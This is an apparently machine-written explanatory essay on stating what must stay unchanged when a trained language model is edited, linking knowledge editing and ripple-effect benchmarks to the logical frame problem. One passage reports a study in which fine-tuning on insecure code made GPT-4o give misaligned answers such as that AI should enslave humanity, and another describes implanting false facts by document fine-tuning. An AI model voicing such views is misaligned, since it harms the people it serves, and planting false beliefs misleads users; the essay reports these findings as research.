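# Specifying what must stay unchanged when altering a trained model's behavior

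## What it means to change a model and keep the rest

A language model is a program that predicts text, and nearly everything it does depends on a large set of numbers learned in training. People continue to alter these models after training. For example, a company may find that its assistant has a wrong fact about somebody, or that its answers run too long, and want to change that one thing and keep the rest. The change is usually easy to describe, but hardly anyone writes down what should stay the same, which includes the model's behavior on every other input it might receive.

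Engineers can change a trained model's behavior in four main ways. They can put instructions in its input (prompting), train it further on new examples (fine-tuning), calculate a correction to selected numbers inside it (weight editing), or adjust its internal signals while it runs (activation steering). The methods act at different points in the computation, which affects what else they can disturb.

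### Weights, activations and the next token

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), "Berlin" should get the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. The output is the whole list of probabilities. Someone who looks only at the most likely token, "Berlin", cannot tell whether "Bonn" or "Paris" came second.

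Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Scalpel and Brush*, worked with a small mathematics model that has 1.54 billion of them, arranged in 28 layers. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way from a particular input to its output, so every input produces its own. In this model each token position carries a list of 1,536 activations, which researchers call the residual stream. A layer reads the list and adds corrections to it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens; another part, a small feed-forward network, adds a correction of its own. After the last layer the model turns the list into one score for each of its 151,936 tokens, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the notation of *A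 Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the last step is

p = softmax(W · LN(h)),

where h is the final residual stream, LN rescales it, and W is a matrix with one row for each token.

A model uses the same weights for every input, and every layer writes into the same residual stream. Researchers who edit weights assume that training has put some behaviors mostly in one place, but the architecture does not reserve separate weights for facts about a man's employer and for French grammar.

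Generation adds a second difficulty because the model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own earlier tokens. Koltcov and colleagues had their model always pick the most likely token, and they point out that a weight change that alters even one choice changes all the text after it. Two models with almost the same probabilities can therefore write quite different answers.

### Where the four methods intervene

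Prompting adds tokens to the input, usually before the user's text, and leaves the weights unchanged. The added tokens produce their own activations, and attention carries their influence to later positions. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) traces this route in detail.

Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, adjusting the weights step by step to make the wanted outputs more likely. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the original weights are lost unless somebody keeps a copy. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a variant that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, which an engineer can later merge into the originals.

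Weight editing calculates a change to a chosen part of the weights. ROME, a well-known editing method, searches for the layer that matters most for a fact and writes the new fact there with one simple adjustment to one matrix. All other weights stay the same.

Activation steering adds a steering vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The weights stay frozen, and the operator can adjust the vector's strength.

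The last two overlap more than their names suggest. Koltcov and colleagues note that each column of a feed-forward network's output matrix is a direction, which the network adds to the residual stream in proportion to the activation of one of its neurons. Editing a column therefore amounts to adding a steering vector that is active only for some inputs.

Leaving a model's weights unchanged makes an alteration easy to undo, since anyone can delete a prompt or switch off a steering vector, but it does little to guarantee that the rest of the behavior stays the same while the alteration is in force. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, covering prompting, LoRA, full fine-tuning and many kinds of steering, for getting two models to express a given concept in their answers. It also scored side effects, including whether the answers still addressed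 the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 2. On the smaller model, a fixed instruction in the prompt and LoRA each lowered that relevance score by 0.304 points, but LoRA brought out the concept more strongly (a gain of 1.08 points against 0.77). A more carefully written prompt lowered relevance by only 0.111 points. No steering method on either model achieved a stronger effect than that prompt without more side effects overall, even though steering doesn't change the weights. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) similarly found, across 67 behaviors on three models, that steering rarely changes only the behavior it targets.

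### Two requests

Two ordinary requests will serve as running examples, and a difference between them will matter later.

In the first, a model answers that a man called Bob works at UPS. Bob works at Google, and somebody wants the model to answer accordingly. Employment is a stock case in this research; *MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark for edited models, includes the question template "Who is the employer of [S]?", with a person's name in place of the S. The requester would also expect the following, and would probably not think to mention it:

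- The model's answers about Bob's wife, parents and hobbies stay the same.
- Other people who work at UPS, and other people called Bob, keep their employers.
- "Google" does not start turning up in answers that have nothing to do with Bob.
- The model translates, writes code and does arithmetic as well as before.

Someone who asks for one fact to be changed also needs the facts that depend on it to change. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, describe the goal of knowledge editing as encoding the new fact without changing any other aspect of the model's knowledge, which taken literally would rule those changes out. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, built small simulated worlds in which people change jobs, and had to work out what else each job change alters. When Bob moves to Google, the list of Google's employees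 changes, and so do the lists of coworkers for Bob, everyone at Google and everyone at his old company. A model that gives Bob's new employer but still names his old colleagues as his current ones has preserved too much. The goal as worded also doesn't specify whether the edited model should treat "Bob used to work at UPS" as true, which depends on whether he has just changed jobs or the model was wrong from the start.

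The second request is to make an assistant more concise. Here the unspoken expectations might be these:

- Answers stay correct, and they still cover every part of the question.
- Warnings about real dangers survive the shortening.
- Code still runs.
- A user who asks for a long essay gets one.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Anthropic tried to make its Claude coding assistant less wordy in April 2026. Among other measures to rein in Opus 4.7, then its newest model, engineers added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The line limited text between the assistant's actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released the change on April 16, after several weeks of internal testing showed no loss in performance. While investigating users' complaints, engineers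 ran a broader set of evaluations and found a 3% drop on one of them for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

The company attributes the harm to the line in combination with other prompt changes, so the 3% should not be treated as a fixed effect of brevity. It is still plausible that brevity contributed. Anthropic also writes that the model's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, and because a model predicts each token from the text before it, a cap on length can remove text the model would have used, along with padding. Anthropic's own guide to prompting recommends prompts over fine-tuning partly because prompting "maintains the model's broad capabilities". The model does keep those capabilities once someone removes the prompt, but it did not fully keep them while this prompt was in place.

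Any of the four methods could serve either request. The simplest way to correct Bob's employer is to put "Bob works at Google" in front of every question, and *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) includes an editor of this kind in its tests. To make the model concise, one could fine-tune it on short answers or steer it along a direction for brevity. The two requests differ in how many answers they should change. The employer correction should change only a small set, so for almost every other input "the same as before" can mean the same output. Since a concise assistant should answer nearly everything differently, what has to stay the same is some property of the answer, such as its correctness.

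### Target change, invariant, collateral change, retain set

The target change is the change in behavior that the person modifying the model wants, such as naming a new employer for Bob or giving shorter answers. An invariant is a stated condition that must still hold after the change. Examples are "the model names the same spouse for Bob" and "the share of coding problems solved does not fall". The condition must be stated because nobody can check an unstated expectation.

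A collateral change is any change in behavior that the requester did not want, whether or not an invariant forbade it. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that changes where a model places the Louvre, from Paris to London. The edited model may also become more likely to produce related words such as "Big Ben" when it mentions the Louvre. An invariant about the location of other museums would not cover this change.

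Some collateral changes are so unrelated to the target that no sensible list of invariants would have included them. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found a broad range of worrying behavior unrelated to code. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the study, reports that the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none. Someone drawing up invariants for a coding exercise would have thought of other programming languages and perhaps mathematics, but it is hard to imagine them adding the model's opinions about the future of humankind.

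A retain set is a sample of inputs on which the model must behave as before. It stands in for "the rest", which is always far larger. The term comes largely from machine unlearning, research on removing the influence of particular training data. *Position* (2026) gives the stricter meaning used in that field, which is all the training data except the part to forget. In the wider sense, a retain set is any sample someone has put together, such as questions about other people's jobs and families for Bob, or a few hundred coding tasks with known solutions for the concise assistant.

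### How far one output lies from another

To require that a model behave "as before" on a retain set, one needs a measure of difference between two outputs. The crudest is whether the likeliest answer is still the same. Hsueh and colleagues give a standard score of this kind, the share of unrelated inputs on which the edited model still gives its old answer. A finer measure compares all the probabilities. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a number saying how far one probability distribution lies from another. For an old distribution P and a new one Q it is

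D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. After an edit that had nothing to do with this question, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The terms of the sum are:

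- first answer: 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.7) = 0
- second answer: 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.139
- third answer: 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ −0.069

The divergence is about 0.069 nats. The top answer is unchanged, so a test that checks only the top answer detects no change. But the second and third answers have swapped ranks, and a user whose system samples from the probabilities will now see the answer that was third twice as often.

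The top answer can also change while the divergence stays small. If the probabilities of two answers go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the top answer flips, but the divergence is only about 0.0008 nats. So neither a small average divergence nor unchanged answers guarantees the other. Divergences also add up along a text. If each of a hundred successive tokens contributed 0.069 nats, the total divergence from the original for the passage would be about 6.9 nats.

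The order of the two distributions usually matters, since D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ. (They are equal in both cases above because the new model only swaps two probabilities.) *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a common training method in unlearning that puts the changed model first. The method adds the average KL divergence between the changed model and the original over the retain set to the training objective, so that training pushes toward the target change but penalizes every departure from the original on those inputs. Inputs outside the retain set add nothing to the penalty.

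### Three questions

Changing a model while keeping the rest of its behavior raises three problems. The first is stating the invariants, the things that should stay the same. The list has no natural end, and some neighboring facts, like Bob's coworkers, ought to change. (Researchers call the set of inputs on which the output should change the scope of the target change.) The second is finding violations. Several weeks of testing at a leading company missed a loss that a broader set of tests then showed. The third is establishing what can be guaranteed. A test on a retain set covers the inputs in it and supports, at best, a statistical estimate about others like them. A certificate is a proof that an invariant holds for every case in a stated set. Some weight-editing methods aim at something similar by confining the edit to the null space, the directions in which a weight matrix can change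 without affecting its outputs on a given set of inputs. How useful such a proof is depends on which inputs are in the set, and therefore on how well the invariants were stated.

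## The frame problem, or why "everything else stays the same" is hard to state

Artificial intelligence researchers had trouble specifying what stays the same long before anyone trained a language model. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe in logic how actions change the world, so that a computer could work out the results of a plan. In one example, a person looks up a phone number and then calls it. To prove that the call would go through, McCarthy and Hayes had to add an assumption that people take for granted, that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They called this difficulty the frame problem, and philosophers later borrowed the name for a wider question about how anyone can tell what a change doesn't affect.

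### Painting and moving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the original problem with two rules:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has color c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Suppose we have only two rules, that painting an object gives it the new color and that moving an object puts it in the new place. Object A is red and stands in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the rules prove only that it is in the garden. They establish that A is blue right after the painting, but neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its color. A conclusion follows deductively only if it holds in every situation compatible with the rules, and these rules are compatible with a situation in which moving a blue object turns it red.

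The obvious repair is to write the missing facts down. Formulas that state what an action does not change are called frame axioms, and this example needs two:

- If x had color c before Move(x, p), it has color c afterward.
- If x was at position p before Paint(x, c), it is at position p afterward.

The proof now works, but the method scales badly. With M actions and N properties, there are M × N action-property pairs, and almost every pair needs its own frame axiom because most actions leave most properties alone. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, where each action changes three properties, would need 300 statements about effects and 99,700 about non-effects. A blanket rule doesn't help either. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Dennett considers "If anything is blue, it stays blue" and rejects it because it is false in any world that contains red paint.

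Someone who wants to correct what a model says about Bob's employer also expects his wife, his hobbies and French grammar to stay the same, without saying so. These expectations have the form of frame axioms, which state what an action leaves unchanged. The list is long for the same reason in both cases, because almost everything should stay the same.

### The law of inertia and the Yale shooting problem

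The designer would like to write one general rule that an action leaves a property as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985), a note in McCarthy's computer files, words it as "Generally, things remain as they were".

The word "generally" is hard to express in classical logic, which is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If we conclude that an object kept its color when it was moved, and then learn that it was moved into a pot of paint, we should withdraw the conclusion, but a monotonic logic doesn't allow this. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel earlier conclusions.

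One common method uses a predicate, Abnormal, to mark exceptions. A property persists through an action unless it is abnormal with respect to that action, and the computer considers only accounts of events in which as little as possible is abnormal. The 1985 note applies this to six blocks, three of them on a table, when somebody moves a fourth onto the table. Minimizing abnormality makes the fourth block the only exception, so the other five correctly stay where they were.

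Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, who worked at Yale, then found a very short story that defeats the recipe. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, set it out as follows. Somebody is alive at the start. Three actions follow: load a gun, wait, shoot. Shooting with a loaded gun kills the victim. Everyone expects the victim to be dead at the end, but the recipe permits two accounts:

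| Action | Expected account | Unexpected account |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The gun becomes loaded | The gun becomes loaded |
| Wait | Nothing changes | The gun becomes unloaded |
| Shoot | The victim dies | Nothing changes |

Apart from the loading, the only exception to inertia is the death in the expected account and the gun becoming unloaded in the unexpected one. Neither set of exceptions contains the other, so minimizing them gives no reason to prefer the expected account. Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, describe how the unexpected account arises by reasoning backward in time. If one first applies the default to the victim, who was alive and so stays alive, the gun can't have been loaded when it was fired, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, contrary to its own default.

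The Yale problem is about inference, so applying it to training is an analogy, but I think the two are close in one respect. In both, "change as little as possible" does not single out the change somebody wants.

Two altered models can both output Google as Bob's employer and differ from the original by the same total amount, even though one of them also has a change that nobody would accept.

Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the accounts in which changes come as late as possible. This gives the right answer for the shooting but wrong answers for other stories. According to Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, researchers now generally accept that a logic should exclude changes that no action caused, rather than minimize changes.

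### Reiter's successor state axioms

Raymond Reiter published a solution of this kind in 1991. For each property, the designer writes one axiom that lists everything that can make the property true or false. For color it would read: object x has color c after an action if and only if the action was painting x in color c, or x had color c before and the action was not painting x in some other color. Reiter called these successor state axioms. Their general form is

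P(do(a, s)) ↔ γ(a, s),

where s is a situation, do(a, s) is the situation that results from action a, and γ is a condition on the action and on how things stood before it. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the axiom for a light switch, where U means that the switch is up and T is the action of toggling it:

U(do(a, s)) ↔ (¬U(s) ∧ a = T) ∨ (U(s) ∧ a ≠ T).

The switch is up after an action if it was down and somebody toggled it, or if it was up and the action was anything else. The condition a ≠ T replaces a separate frame axiom for every action except toggling. The number of axioms therefore grows only with the number of properties, and the household robot needs about 1,000 axioms instead of 99,700. In the Yale story, the axiom for the gun lists the actions that can unload it. Waiting is not on the list, so the gun stays loaded and the victim dies.

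The weakness of this solution is that "if and only if" asserts that the list is complete. Vo and Foo note that many solutions of this type assume that the reasoner knows every action that can change a property and that actions always succeed. The second assumption fails if a shooting victim is wearing a bulletproof jacket. Within such limits, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

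### The spoon in the cup

Inertia can also preserve too much. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. The room temperature and the teapot's location have not changed, but if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that leaves all its other records alone will then have the wrong location for the spoon. The ramification problem is how to derive such indirect effects without listing them separately for every action.

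One approach divides properties into basic and derived ones. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe a room where the light is on only if two switches are both up or both down. Actions affect only the switches, and after each action a fixed law determines whether the light is on. Bob's case fits this pattern. A database that stores each person's employer and works out coworkers on request will never list Bob's former colleagues as his current ones. (Belief revision studies which beliefs should change when one is corrected.) A language model's architecture does not mark employers as stored and coworkers as calculated.

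### When to stop thinking

A robot with a few dozen records can check them all after every action, but one with millions of beliefs can't, so philosophers asked how it could determine which ones to reconsider. Dennett called this "a new, deep epistemological problem" and illustrated it with three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and comes out too. Its successor, R1D1, deduces the side effects of its plans. Its bomb explodes just after it proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the color of the walls. The designers then build R2D1, which sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones. It is still listing irrelevant ones when its bomb explodes.

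Most programs avoid R1D1's fate by updating the records an action is known to affect without checking the rest, which researchers call the sleeping-dog strategy. This saves time, but the program repeats R1's mistake whenever its rules omit an effect. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked how the robot could ever tell that it had finished revising, and called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

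Which facts are relevant depends on the robot's task, so telling it to consider only what is relevant is not enough. For a robot making tea, it matters that somebody can now fill the cup, while for one cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is bare. An engineer could write rules about what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognize the context. Hubert Dreyfus objected that it could recognize a context only from features it had already selected as relevant in some broader context, which leads to "a regress of contexts".

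Lormand (1991), in *Framing the Frame Problem*, thinks philosophers made an ordinary engineering problem look deep. His robot searches backward from its goal. To save its battery, it must separate the battery from the bomb, so it looks only at rules about where things are and soon finds that anything on a wagon moves with it. Lormand would handle unusual connections, such as a bomb set off by squeaking wheels, by ranking rules according to how reliable and useful experience and science have shown them to be. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, also advise against taking Fodor's version too seriously, although they consider his concerns worth addressing.

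Lormand's answer is convincing for a robot that has to rescue a battery, but it helps less with a request to keep everything else the same, because that request gives no goal to search backward from. Lormand observes that no effect is irrelevant to a system whose only task is to report all the effects of an event. Someone looking for collateral changes in a model is in much the same position.

Dennett's remarks on the phrase "other things being equal" apply here almost word for word. People use the phrase because it saves them from saying which other things they mean, and they wouldn't need it if they could list them. Colleagues who share a sense of what matters can understand "Change Bob's employer and keep everything else the same," but the instruction can't serve as a test, because a test consists of particular questions that somebody has to choose.

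### Fridgeons

The law of inertia rests on the observation that most things don't change when somebody acts. Fodor asked which things we are counting. He defined a fridgeon as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. When he turns the fridge on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, so this trivial act changes an astronomical number of facts. If we count properties like this one, we can no longer claim that most actions leave most properties unchanged.

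The 1985 note contains a less contrived case. A ball reaches the end of a curved track, and two people apply the same law of inertia, assuming that it will go on doing what it was doing. One describes the ball as moving in a circle and predicts that it will keep circling. The other describes it as moving in a certain direction at a certain speed and correctly predicts a straight line.

Lormand replies that a system need not store facts about fridgeons. It can keep the definition in a kind of dictionary, store only whether the fridge is on, and work out facts about fridgeons when asked, so flipping the switch requires one update. This resolves the worry about computing time but leaves open which properties ought to count. Lormand concedes that a system for which fridgeon facts were vital would have to update them all.

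That concession seems right for altered models, too. Fine-tuning shifts the exact probability of the next token on nearly every input, even if only slightly. By that measure almost everything has changed, yet the model's top answers might be almost all the same. A statement that a model is "98% unchanged" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which property is being measured.

### From databases to networks

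The argument that altering a neural network raises a frame problem of its own has four steps:

1. The wanted effects of a change are few, and its non-effects are many.
2. In a database, entries that nobody touches stay as they were.
3. In a network the same weights serve many behaviors, so a change to the weights comes with no such default.
4. Somebody therefore has to state what to preserve, check it on samples, or build it into the method of change.

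The logic literature supports the claim about few effects for actions such as painting and moving objects, so extending it to models is an analogy, and one with limits. Fodor pointed out that some actions change a great many things, and the encyclopedia gives the example of detonating a bomb. Correcting what a model says about Bob's employer resembles painting an object. Making an assistant concise is closer to detonating a bomb if we count the texts that change, but closer to painting if we count errors.

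The claim about databases is true of storage, but an entry that stays unchanged can still become false, as the spoon example shows. The analogy also tends to hide a difference between the two cases. In the painting example, the object does keep its color when somebody moves it, and the frame axiom only supplies the missing proof. In a network, the unwanted change may actually happen, and writing down that "the answer about Bob's wife stays the same" does not prevent it.

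The step about shared weights follows from how networks compute, and a network with two weights is enough to show the consequence. Suppose the network multiplies its two inputs by the weights 2 and 1 and adds the results. A question about Bob is represented by the inputs (1, 0), one about Alice by (0.6, 0.8) and one about Carla by (0, 1). An engineer wants the output for Bob to be 3.

| Weights | Bob | Alice | Carla |
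|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (original) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 3 and 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 |

Raising the first weight to 3 corrects Bob's output but also changes Alice's, which nobody mentioned. The engineer can restore Alice's output by lowering the second weight to 0.25, but then Carla's falls from 1 to 0.25. Fixing Bob's new value and Alice's old one determines both weights, so the engineer has no freedom left to protect anyone else's output. A real model has billions of weights, which allow much more freedom, but it also has far more than three questions to protect.

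The example does not show that the damage must be large. A very small change to the weights usually changes the probabilities only slightly, so networks have a rough inertia. But unlike a database, they don't guarantee that everything outside an edit stays exactly the same, and small shifts sometimes add up to a different answer. Only experiments can show how much changes in practice, and the insecure-code experiment and the study of 67 behaviors both found changes beyond the target.

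Published work on the frame problem in networks mostly concerns how a mind works out what is relevant. Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, reject the view that networks can easily see the relevant consequences of an event, and conclude that the problem is no less serious for them than for classical systems. They doubted that networks could encode large amounts of complexly structured information, a doubt that today's language models have considerably weakened. Samuels (2010), in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, defends the classical account of reasoning and argues that some versions of the relevance problem are hard research issues for any satisfactory account of cognition. Both works support the view that networks don't escape the philosophers' problem, but neither conclusion is about what happens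 to other behaviors when somebody changes the weights.

Logicians have largely solved the technical problem, which is one objection to the four-step argument, but engineers lack the information they would need to borrow the solution. Reiter's solution requires a complete list of what can change each property. That list is short for a gun, but for a model's answer about Bob's wife it would have to cover every combination of weight changes that alters the answer, and nobody has such a list. An engineer can run the changed model and check the answer, but this tests only one change on one question.

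Another objection is that a network need not contain sentence-like beliefs. The encyclopedia's teacup robot example covers only designs that store them, and Fodor and Pylyshyn count among connectionism's supporters philosophers who think that notions like belief mislead psychologists. If a model has no entry for Bob's employer, there is no list of entries to search and no question of when to stop searching, which removes part of the philosophers' problem. But it also means there are no other entries that would have stayed unchanged. The invariant still applies because it is a condition on answers, and one can require a model to name the same wife without supposing that it stores a sentence about her.

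The strongest practical objection is that engineers can restore the default by freezing weights. But freezing some of the weights doesn't preserve the outputs, which also depend on whatever the engineer changed. It works better to keep the whole original model and send only questions about Bob to an altered copy. The output for every other question is then computed exactly as before, as in a database. This offers little for the concise assistant, because nearly every question would go to the copy. Even for Bob, somebody still has to decide which questions are about him. "Where does Bob work?" clearly is, but the right answer to "Who works at UPS?" has also changed, even though that question never mentions him.

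## Which other answers should change when one fact is changed

An edit's scope is the set of inputs on which the model's output should change. The edit spreads too far if it also changes answers to questions outside the scope. For instance, after Bob's employer is corrected from UPS to Google, the model might answer that his brother works at Google too. The edit doesn't spread far enough if the model still gives the old answer to a question inside the scope, such as naming Bob's UPS colleagues as his current coworkers.

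Nobody can count either kind of failure without first deciding what the scope contains, and that is hard even for a simple, true fact. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, take a model that names *Renaissance* as Beyoncé's latest album and change the answer to *Cowboy Carter*. They then consider four other questions:

| Question about Beyoncé | Effect of the edit |
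|---|---|
| How many studio albums has she released? | Affected: the answer is now eight |
| What is her birthplace? | Unaffected: still Texas |
| How many songs has she written? | Affected, but it is unclear how |
| Has she written a country album? | Unclear whether it is affected at all |

The edit contains only a title, without the number of songs on the album, their writers or the genre, so it supplies no correct answer for a test of the songs or the country album.

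### The RippleEdits benchmark

Early tests of edited models checked that the new fact survived rephrasing and that unrelated facts stayed put. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, added the facts in between. They called the changes that an edit implies its ripple effects, which are the ramifications of the frame problem under another name, and built a benchmark called RippleEdits to test them. One of their examples adds a man called Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince:

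| Kind of test | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince | Yes |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's | Yes |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) now include Carminowe | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | "Prince Roger Nelson" has the new sibling too | Yes |
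| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | No |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | No |

Edits differ greatly in how many other facts they affect, and Cohen and colleagues call this number an edit's severity. Changing Rome's country from Italy to France also changes the Colosseum's country, the language people speak in Rome and much else, while adding a sibling for Prince changes little. To keep the task finite, their benchmark covers only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object.

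The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Cohen and colleagues wrote question templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations. They collected 2,000 real facts recently added to the database, and made up 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen entities and 1,000 about popular ones. Each edit has roughly 19 to 27 test questions. They scored only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model could produce correctly before the edit.

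The three weight-editing methods tested averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy, on models that are small and old by today's standards. Questions that used another name for the subject were easy, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting. Accuracy on logical generalization varied widely. With ROME on the model GPT-J, it was 53.8% for random entities but 5.5% for popular ones, which have more facts depending on them. The best method left the weights unchanged and put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" and stating the new fact in front of each question. It beat ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model.

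Cohen and colleagues also read 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. The old answer survived in at most 32% of the failures for any combination. With ROME on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5% of failures, something like "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. So an edit can remove an old answer without supplying the new one, and a test that only checks for surviving old answers would miss this.

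RippleEdits does not check whether an edit changes the model's answers about distant facts, such as the population of Poland after an edit to the capital of France. Cohen and colleagues say such a test is hard to build, partly because it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

### Do edits spread better now?

Newer weight-editing methods still have trouble updating the facts that follow from an edit. *SUIT* (2025) reports a test of AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect existing knowledge, on 100 RippleEdits changes to facts about popular entities. AlphaEdit scored 100% on aliases and on preserving other objects of the same relation, but only 21% on logical generalization and 48% and 0% on the two kinds of composition. It kept 60% of the subject's unrelated facts.

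Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both failures on the same edits, using GPT-J and five methods. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit updated more consequences than the average (66.8%) and did the most damage (71.2%). GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, updated the most consequences (68.2%) and did the least damage (54.5%), so the two don't always rise together. The figures for AlphaEdit differ from those in *SUIT* because the samples and scores differ, so neither set gives a general error rate.

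Edits more often damaged facts that should have stayed the same when those facts lay close to the edited fact in the model's internal representation. Dependent facts at a moderate distance changed correctly more often than those very close to the edit, perhaps because it is hard to give different new answers to facts the model represents in nearly the same way. Huang and colleagues note that these are correlations.

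Good scores on an edit's consequences also call for caution, because models can answer some RippleEdits questions by copying from the edited fact, as *PropMEND* (2025) points out. In the alias questions, for example, the right answer is the object the editor has just inserted. *ChainEdit* (2025) focuses instead on logical generalization. It uses explicit logical rules to find what follows from an edit, and whoever writes those rules decides part of the edit's scope by hand.

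Fine-tuning on many documents carries a fact much further. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit and synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on tens of thousands of machine-written articles and textbook passages that take the fact for granted. Then they asked about things several steps away, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Prompting and document training often affected these answers, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to. (The prompted models often abandoned the false fact when somebody challenged it.)

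Training on documents can also spread a fact too far. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions until the researchers put a marker at the start of each document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about one false fact left its scores on three capability benchmarks within noise, but the model lost its ability to tell real entities from invented ones.

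Sutradhar and Roger instead trained a single model to treat any statement in a special field of the prompt as true. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new ones in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model, and it kept most of its ability to tell what is real. They also had to teach it to leave the fact out of answers where it was irrelevant, so the training data included unrelated questions paired with the original model's answers.

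A small experiment suggests that a model's size affects which failure is more likely: changing unrelated facts or leaving related ones unchanged. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes training two Llama models on documents with wrong baking instructions. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads internal activations, estimated how true each model represented a statement to be. In the 3-billion-weight model, the false fact's score rose by 0.53 and the scores of related statements rose by 0.27, but the scores of unrelated statements also changed. In the 8-billion-weight model, the false fact's score rose by 0.38, while the scores of related statements hardly changed (−0.02) and those of unrelated statements were more stable than in the smaller model. The study covers only two model sizes, three false facts and 20 statements of each kind, so the pattern may not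 hold for larger models.

### The deduction anchor

These tests are harder to score than they seem because one edit can have several consistent outcomes. Cohen and colleagues use Prince's mother as an example of a fact that should not change when Carminowe becomes his sibling. But one of the logical rules in their paper derives a person's mother from a sibling's mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother. Prince's mother could instead stay the same if Carminowe's changed, or if the two men were half-brothers with different mothers. The edit doesn't specify which of these outcomes is correct.

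Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EvEdit*, call the missing ingredient the deduction anchor. It is the part of the old knowledge that we hold fixed during the edit, so that we can derive consequences from it. Write K for the old knowledge, E for the edit, A for the anchor and B(X) for everything that follows logically from X. The new knowledge is then

K′ = B((K \ D) ∪ E), where D = {p ∈ K : ¬p ∈ B(A ∪ E)}.

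We work out what follows from the anchor and the edit together. We then discard every old statement that contradicts these consequences, add the edit to the statements that remain, and draw all the conclusions that follow.

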